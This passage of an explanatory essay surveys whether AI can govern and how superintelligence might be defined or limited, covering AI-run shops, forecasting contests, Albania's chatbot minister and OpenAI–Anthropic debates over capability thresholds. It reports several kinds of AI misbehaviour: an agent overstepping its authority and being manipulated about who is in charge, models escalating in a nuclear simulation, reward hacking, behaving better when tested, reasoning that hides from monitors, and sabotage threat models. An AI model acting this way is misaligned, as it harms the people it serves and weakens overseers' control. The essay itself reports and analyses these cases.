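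Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, also pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals for each season. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
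| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. If the teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The bots also varied widely in quality. A team made up of all 274 scored −12.08.

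The questions in these contests are mostly about what will happen, but the prime minister needs to know what will happen if she closes the schools and if she does not. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

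Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Governments tend to close schools when an epidemic is already bad, so the answer to "If the schools close, how many people will die?" may be a high number even though closing them saves lives. A prime minister deciding whether to close schools needs to know the causal effect of closing them, with everything else held fixed.

One way to estimate it is to forecast separately for many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in whether the schools close. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team, but an AI system would only need more computing power. At least one company tries something like this, according to Alexander, but no study shows how well it works. Nobody can observe what would have happened in real life under the other choice, so the institute is running tests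 in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

Some limits to prediction may also apply to both people and AI. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article from *The Economist*, raises this possibility. If so, governing will involve a good deal of guesswork whether people or AI do it.

### Running a business

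Managing even a small firm involves committing money and people, unlike entering a forecasting contest. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale of progress: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. AI at the fifth level can do the work of an organisation. That would be an enormous change, but AI could do all of a company's work while a human board kept the authority to set the company's purpose.

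The best-documented attempts to put AI in charge are much smaller. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models and better tools, including a customer database and a record of what each item cost. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

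Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, neither of which earned the shop anything. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Cash. Simple procedures worked better than the AI chief executive, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius and Cash ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. A government that used one AI system to check another would face the same problem if both came from the same developer.

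Several of the remaining failures concerned law and authority:

- Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security officer, at $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum.
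- During a vote on what to call the AI chief executive, a member of staff named Mihir suggested a name, and a colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius ended up announcing that Mihir had won election as the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to intervene.

The last mistake would be very serious in a government, where a system must take orders only from people entitled to give them. Anthropic suspects many of these errors came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

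Andon Labs has since given AI more to manage. Fortune (2026) reports that the lab's lead agents advertised for staff, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers on their own. Lukas Petersson, the lab's co-founder, describes the businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". In San Francisco, the lab signed a three-year lease on a shop and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and one instruction, to make a profit.

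Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired two people. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that one of them came in late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess the worker. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The lab is the legal employer, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. By mid-September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes. A clerk told another magazine, "It's almost like I'm running the store", although he also called Luna a decent manager.

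Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, and Project Vend used even older models, so a current model would probably do better. The experiments are more useful for showing which abilities management requires beyond intelligence, such as remembering one's own rules and refusing a persuasive customer.

### Conflicting interests and crises

AI has shown some promise in helping people with opposing views find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain discussed divisive political questions in small groups. Each member wrote an opinion. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward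 those with the widest support. Members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest lead at a task most governments find difficult, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the machine had no power in the experiment. It proposed wording and the participants judged it, so the design included the consent that Estlund requires. The groups also didn't have to act on what they agreed. Parents and doctors might all sign a statement that schools should be the last places to close, but the prime minister would still have to decide what to close and when.

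A crisis leaves little time for mediation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Their strategic reasoning was sophisticated, but the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop them from escalating. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Even under acute pressure, no model chose accommodation or withdrawal; at most, they reduced the level of violence.

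A simulation has no real casualties, and a language model may respond as if it were writing a thriller, in which leaders seldom back down. The models also date from 2025, but a government would still need strong evidence that a newer model behaved differently before giving it any part in such a decision. The study also shows why a good forecasting record isn't enough. A system can predict an opponent's moves well and still choose badly, because the choice depends on how much weight it gives to avoiding war.

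### Albania's AI minister

The most famous case of delegation to AI involves very little delegation. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a chatbot called Diella as a minister and announced that it would take over decisions on public tenders, to rid them of corruption. Diella had started out as a virtual assistant. The state's information agency created it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person was legally accountable for it from the start.

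Rama later presented a new model of centralised procurement and stressed that humans would still make the decisions. In the speech, which the Media and Information Agency published in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to begin building the electronic system. Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so firms would not have to collect certificates. It would also oversee how specifications were drafted, price ceilings calculated and bids evaluated, but Rama said it was still being prepared for these tasks. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to the same agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Diella's part in the launch was a video message, 24 ore reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e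 ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

So Diella was called a minister long before it did the work of one. A year after the appointment, prosecutors were investigating the agency that developed Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations concern people and do not show that anyone tampered with the software. But officials may still be able to bribe the people who maintain an AI system, even if they cannot bribe the system itself.

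### Losing control by small steps

Delegation that is less visible may matter more. Suppose the prime minister's successors use an AI system for every public health decision. At first it summarises the evidence. After a few years it recommends options, and ministers accept 19 out of 20. The ministry then cuts the staff who check the recommendations. Eventually no minister dares to overrule the system, because she would take the blame if she were wrong. Ministers no longer make the decisions, although they keep the legal authority to do so.

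*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could gradually lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any single transformative advance in AI. All three serve people tolerably well today, partly because they depend on people. A government needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and fight its wars, so it has reasons to keep them content even between elections. Those reasons weaken if AI does the work instead. Competition pushes each firm and government to delegate to AI once it is cheaper or faster than people. Losses of human influence in one area also spread to others, as when companies that no longer need workers lobby for laws that workers would have opposed. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an existential catastrophe.

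In the gradual scenario, every system can do exactly what its owner asks, whereas METR describes a danger in which AGI that runs major corporate, military or governmental functions uses its position for sabotage because its aims conflict with human intentions. The gradual scenario also does not depend on when AGI arrives. Machines might already be making most of the decisions by the time people agreed that a machine was fit to govern.

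Much depends on whether relying on AI improves people's judgement or weakens it. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and the public about what they expected in the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 58.3% expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions. Only 36.9% of the public agreed, while 39% of the public expected people to get worse. Knowing more about AI does not give the experts special insight into how people will behave once advice is easy to get and usually right.

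The main objection to the gradual scenario is that people would notice and push back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this scenario for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose power. People losing jobs and influence would have years to vote, strike, sue and demand new laws, which could slow the progress the scenario depends on. They could also ask their own AI systems to warn them about what was happening.

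Kulveit and colleagues think the outcome can be prevented, but they expect that to take substantial effort, including regulation and international coordination. Their argument also implies that pushing back gets harder with time, since a strike has no force once employers can do without the strikers. The reply is most convincing where delegation is public and easy to reverse. Albania could dismiss Diella tomorrow with little disruption. A health ministry that had let its epidemiologists go would need years to train new ones, and a country whose rivals let AI direct their armed forces might decide that stopping was too dangerous.

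## Superintelligence as outperforming humans on every dimension

The turning-point claim also holds that machines will go beyond AGI and outperform people at everything. Most published definitions of superintelligence require slightly less, and the difference affects whether anyone could confirm that a machine had met them.

### Four definitions

I. J. Good, whose feedback loop Vinge took up, gave the earliest well-known definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". This definition requires the machine to beat the best person at every intellectual activity, but Good's argument needed only one, the design of machines.

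The philosopher Nick Bostrom relaxed the standard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he required an intellect to greatly outperform humans only in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, and "of interest" excludes domains that nobody cares about. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it can only play chess. Bostrom left open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious.

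The top level on Google DeepMind's scale is "Superhuman", which means better than 100% of people. Some narrow systems reached it years ago. Morris and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess engine Stockfish. A superintelligence would have to outperform everyone at a wide range of tasks, and might also do things no person can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals. The level sets no minimum margin, so a system that beat every human record only slightly would reach it without "far surpassing" anyone.

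The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Much better" means that the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. For example, if the median programmer fixes 40 bugs a month and the best fixes 100, a superintelligence would have to fix 220.

Only Good's definition covers every dimension, so it is far harder to satisfy than definitions that require "virtually all". Suppose a machine has a 99% chance of beating the best human at each of 500 cognitive tasks, independently of the others. On average it wins 495, which would count as "virtually all", but its chance of winning all 500 is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. In practice the chance would be higher, because a machine that is good at one task tends to be good at similar ones, but adding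 tasks can only lower it.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom distinguished three ways in which an intellect could be superior.

A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagined a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Such a mind would outperform people when time is limited, though a person given enough years could produce the same thesis.

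Speed also helps less when the work involves waiting. Imagine a ten-year drug project with nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for cells to grow. A mind 10,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about eight hours, but the cells still take a year, so the project runs only about ten times faster.

A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Companies and scientific communities are weak versions of this. The advantage depends on how easily the work can be divided. A hundred thousand copies of a good lawyer could review a hundred thousand contracts in the time one copy takes to review a single contract, but copies of a mathematician would speed up a proof much less if each step depended on the last.

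A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares the gap to the one between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees would not produce a theory of gravity even if they had more time or there were more of them, and some ideas may be out of our reach in the same way. This form is the hardest to test for, since people might be unable to follow the work that demonstrated it.

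Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. If he is right, which one comes first matters less in the long run. The differences between them still matter a good deal when judging whether a particular machine is superintelligent now, because a mind that thinks faster would do well on different tests from one that thinks more deeply.

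### Three tests applied to one machine

"Better than humans" can mean better on each ability, better on a weighted average, or better than the best human on each ability. The invented scores below, out of 100, show how much the results of these tests can differ. The "best human" is a different person in each row.

| Ability | Capable professional | Best human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 95 | 99 |
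| Programming | 60 | 92 | 98 |
| Forecasting | 55 | 85 | 88 |
| Persuasion | 65 | 94 | 80 |
| Reading charts | 75 | 96 | 60 |
| **Average (equal weights)** | **63** | **92.4** | **85** |

If superintelligence means outperforming humans on every dimension, a machine that is worse than a professional at reading charts does not qualify, however good it is at mathematics.

The AI's weighted average is 85, and the professional's is 63. Even if the AI scored zero on reading charts, it would still average 73. The professional would come out ahead only if reading charts counted for more than about 68% of the total.

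The machine scores below the best human on persuasion and charts. If its developers raised its chart score from 60 to 78, it would outscore the professional on every ability and its average would rise to 88.6, but it would still score below the best human on both.

Whether this machine outperforms humans depends on whether the test is its average performance or its performance on every dimension. Because real capability is uneven, the two tests are likely to disagree for a long time, perhaps years, and systems will usually pass the average test first.

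### One person, the best specialist or everyone together

The table compares the machine with individuals, but people do most of their hardest work in groups. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak. A machine that was better than each Apollo engineer at that engineer's own job might still fail to reach the Moon if it could not coordinate so much work.

An organisation sets a higher standard than any single specialist for a Moon landing, but in chess the best specialist is harder to beat than a group. In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. He won in 62 moves.

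Machines can also work in groups. A system that only equals the world's best chip designer is not superhuman when compared with the best specialist. But a company that ran 50,000 copies of it at 20 times human speed would have the labour of a million top designers, far more than any chip firm has ever employed. Good's definition does not cover this case because it compares a machine with "any man however clever", while Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence is meant to cover it.

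The people in the comparison can also improve by using AI. OpenAI has written of AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI assistance. This stricter standard rises with each new model, because the model also makes the assisted people stronger. In chess, people working with computers beat computers alone for some years after Deep Blue defeated Kasparov in 1997, but engines later became so strong that the human partner added little. By the stricter standard, superintelligence begins only when AI reaches that point across every dimension.

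### Whether there is a scale at all

Some critics reject the comparison altogether. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns. No human could do that, so humans aren't smarter than squirrels in every way, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than humans.

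Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many later studies have confirmed this. A single number can therefore partly summarize a person's mental ability. But the pattern describes differences among humans, whose brains are much alike. It does not follow that one number can summarize the abilities of a language model, which combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that no person does.

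Computer scientists have tried to define a scale that covers any agent. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter (2007) proposed this formula in *Universal Intelligence*:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment it might face, and V is the reward it can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments count for more: a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit description gets about a millionth. The formula applies the weighted-average test to every environment a computer could simulate. No program can calculate K in general, and K also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can bring almost any computable agent's score close to the maximum.

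The stronger reply to Kelly does not need a single scale of intelligence. A machine that beats people on each ability also beats them on any weighted average of those abilities, so nobody has to agree on how much mathematics matters relative to persuasion. This is the great appeal of defining superintelligence as outperforming humans on "every dimension".

This definition requires a list of dimensions, but no complete list exists. A critic can always add another ability, or divide an existing one, until they find something humans still do better than the machine. For example, they could narrow "writing" to "writing sonnets", and then to "writing sonnets in Occitan".

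A tester can partly avoid this problem by fixing a large list of tasks in advance and drawing from it at random. The US government's O*NET database, for example, describes roughly a thousand occupations in terms of some 19,000 tasks. If a machine outperformed humans on all 300 tasks in a random sample, the tester could be about 95% confident that it would do so on at least 99% of the list, which would support a claim about "virtually all" cognitive tasks on the list. No sample could show that the machine would outperform humans on every task, and the list leaves out abilities that nobody is paid to use.

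Another difficulty is that some tasks by their nature require a human. Chess engines have been stronger than any person for about two decades, but none can become world chess champion, because the title is for people. A machine cannot testify to what it felt like to grow up in a particular village, or comfort a widower as someone who has also lost a wife, though it might produce better words for either purpose. Read literally, "every dimension" includes these tasks, which would make superintelligence impossible by definition. The natural solution is to compare only the thinking involved, which the wording "virtually all" already allows.

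The most important reply is that most of these objections are correct but don't make superintelligence less dangerous or less useful. Bostrom listed six abilities that would give a system great power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. A system far ahead of everyone at hacking could disable a country's banks even if it wrote poetry badly. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly argues for watching three particular abilities instead of waiting for AGI.

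This reply seems right, but it changes the claim. If a few abilities are enough to alter history, forecasts of a machine that beats people at everything are about a later and less relevant event. The reply also has to account for weaknesses, because a single lagging ability could hold up the whole effect. For example, a system that designs a superb battery but misreads engineering drawings will depend on people to build the factory.

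### OpenAI's proposed limits

How to measure AI against people became a practical question in late 2026. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposed limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

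Eight days earlier, OpenAI had suggested a measure on which to base such a limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. He also published OpenAI's scores, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that, under Pachocki's proposal, companies would promise not to cross "common limits" until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them.

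According to Constantin, OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It says only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair complaint about a limit with no number, though OpenAI presented the post as a starting point for an agreement.

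### What perplexity measures

Language models learn first by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. At each point the model assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. Suppose a document begins "The farmers were glad because" and continues "rain fell all night". Two models might assign these probabilities to the words that actually appear:

| Next word | Older model | Newer model |
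|---|---|---|
| rain | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| fell | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| all | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| night | 1/4 | 1/4 |

To find the perplexity, multiply the probabilities together, take the root for the number of words, and invert the result:

perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>

The older model's probabilities multiply to 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. The newer model's probabilities multiply to 1/64, which gives a perplexity of about 2.8. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

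Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number and call it the loss. In base 2, the older model's loss is 2 bits per word and the newer model's is 1.5. The loss is also the number of bits per word a computer would need to store the text with the model's help, so the four words would take 8 bits with the older model and 6 with the newer one. Pachocki therefore describes pretraining as training a compressor. According to Stanciuc, the scores OpenAI published are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the latest models. These must be losses, since perplexity cannot go below 1.

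The case for using this measure is that prediction draws on almost every kind of knowledge and skill. A model that knows chemistry will better predict the next line of a chemistry paper, and one that can follow an argument will better predict its conclusion. The loss also keeps falling after models reach top scores on ordinary benchmarks. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training, so it might be an early sign of abilities nobody has tested for yet.

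OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but unlike an IQ score, it does not rank the model against a human population, which matters most for a threshold defined relative to people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next piece of text and found that they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, machines had surpassed people before ChatGPT became famous, when models still could not reliably do arithmetic. Perplexity also does not show which abilities a model has gained. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, reports AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

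### Kaplan's figures and objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's model losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised Pachocki for sharing the data and called loss "an excellent research tool", but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

He mainly objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, gives the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

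| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
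| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A rule that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Similarly, Anthropic's internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores slightly lower.

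*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The capability scores are on one scale, but Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public versions, so Fable 5.2's three-point lead over Astra is hard to interpret.

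The figures show convincingly that a limit on loss alone would miss a great deal. Don't Worry About the Vase drew a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph before Kaplan replied. It noted that pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. The same commentary mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested the models on only a small amount of unseen text. METR found that OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, with no matching acceleration in capability scores. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so he was not relying on loss alone.

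Kaplan also argued that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how training winds down or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Neither would make the finished product worse, and customers do not pay for low loss. To get a worse capability score, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results, and auditors would be more likely to catch the lie.

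His remaining objection concerns safety. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would probably put smaller models through more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or cheat. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments. In its automated audits of four models that went through the later stages of training together, the larger models behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, and models may behave better when they recognise a test.

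OpenAI worries about the opposite, that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would leave monitors less to read. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts the evidence for this, including that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning has become somewhat less legible. He replies that the models people use as monitors will get stronger too. Neither side has shown which risk is greater, and the four audit scores are not enough evidence to decide.

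Training compute, the measure lawmakers have preferred, is also a poor guide to which models are most advanced. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to identify those models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less compute than that, often much less.

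Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability score taken after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Lorica likewise thinks AI's share of the work of building new models and people's ability to monitor those models deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores. A model could reach worrying levels on both measures while still being worse than an ordinary accountant at reading charts.

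## What a historical inflection point is, and the argument that AGI would be one

Whether AGI or superintelligence would be a turning point in history depends partly on the definition. People who call AGI an "inflection point" may mean a bend in a curve, a lasting jump in the growth rate, a date beyond which nobody can predict events, or a permanent change in who controls events. Any of these can happen without the others.

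### Four kinds of turning point

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve starts to bend the other way. The standard example is the S-curve, which often describes how a new technology spreads. If y is the number of homes with electricity in a town of K homes, and r is a constant that sets the pace, a common equation is

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

If electricity spreads through a town of 10,000 homes along an S-curve, the number of homes connected each year rises until 5,000 have electricity, then falls because fewer homes remain. The inflection point comes at 5,000 homes, where the curve is steepest. In this literal sense, saying that AI has reached an inflection point on an S-curve means that its growth has begun to slow.

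Most people who use the phrase "historical inflection point" mean a lasting jump in the growth rate. The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades. If it grew by 30% a year after AGI, output would double about every two years and eight months. A brief jump wouldn't count. For example, a country that grows by 10% in the year after a war is usually just rebuilding what it lost.

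Von Neumann and Vinge were describing a limit on prediction. Such a limit depends on the forecaster as well as the world, and it usually recedes as people approach it. A London merchant in 1750 could not have foreseen railways, and a railway engineer in 1850 could not have foreseen the internet, but neither date was a singularity. The limit can also be nearer for some subjects than for others. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, predicted what 2026 would look like. They found it "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about the social effects, as Kokotajlo conceded.

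A turning point can also be a change in who holds power. Spain's conquest of the Aztec Empire in 1521 removed its rulers for good without making the economy grow faster. If people permanently lost control to AI systems, or to a small group that owned them, that would be a turning point even if economic growth stayed at 3% a year. The argument about gradual disempowerment is that this could happen without a sudden event.

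### Steady growth and runaway growth

Kurzweil's exponential curves could not identify a turning point by themselves, and a little algebra shows why. If output starts at y<sub>0</sub> and grows at a constant rate g, then after t years it is y<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gt</sup>. Moving s years along the curve gives

y<sub>0</sub>e<sup>g(t+s)</sup> = e<sup>gs</sup> × y<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gt</sup>

which is the original curve multiplied by a fixed number. At 3% a year, a century multiplies output by about 19. A chart of one century and a chart of the next would look identical if each had a vertical axis that fitted its own data. Both would seem to have a "knee" where growth takes off, but only because of how the axis was drawn.

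Growth can also be faster than exponential. The simplest equation for this is

dy/dt = a·y<sup>1+b</sup>

Dividing both sides by y shows that the growth rate is a·y<sup>b</sup>. If b is zero, the rate is constant. If b is positive, the rate rises as y rises. To find y at any time, collect the y terms on one side and integrate from time 0 to time t:

y<sup>−(1+b)</sup> dy = a dt

(y<sub>0</sub><sup>−b</sup> − y<sup>−b</sup>) / b = a·t

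y = (y<sub>0</sub><sup>−b</sup> − a·b·t)<sup>−1/b</sup>

The bracket shrinks as time passes, and y becomes infinite when it reaches zero. That happens at time

T = 1 / (a·b·y<sub>0</sub><sup>b</sup>)

The starting growth rate is a·y<sub>0</sub><sup>b</sup>, so T = 1/(b × starting growth rate). The table gives T for an economy that initially grows by 3% a year.

| b | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Growth reaches 30% a year | Blow-up |
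|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1 years | 23.1 years | 23.1 years | Never | Never |
| 0.1 | 22.3 years | 20.8 years | 19.4 years | Year 300 | Year 333 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 years | 13.8 years | 9.8 years | Year 60 | Year 67 |
| 1 | 16.7 years | 8.3 years | 4.2 years | Year 30 | Year 33 |

The blow-up date is very sensitive to b, which nobody can measure precisely. With b at 0.1, the first few doublings would be hard to tell from steady growth. A real economy cannot become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before T.

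In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The world's population on that date was a little over eight billion. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half.

### Farming, industry and what might come next

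World output grew in a similar pattern to population for a long time. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of output took, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong.

| Doubling completed | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |
| After 1995 | More than 20 |

The usual explanation for the acceleration is a loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The economist Michael Kremer tested a version of this theory in 1993 on population estimates going back a million years. The loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to a larger population. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that extending the long-run trend would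 imply massive increases in growth this century, but that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the trend. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, so the present one may end too.

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) instead describes two million years of output as three periods of exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry), with sharp jumps in the growth rate between them. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and the growth rate was about a hundred times higher than in the period before.

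Hanson's figures show how extreme another jump would be. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he estimated that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, roughly 60 times faster than the farming economy did. If the next growth mode were 60 times faster again, output would double every three months, and if it were a hundred times faster, every eight weeks or so. *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that the change will come within a century or so, take less than five years, and leave an economy that doubles at least once a month.

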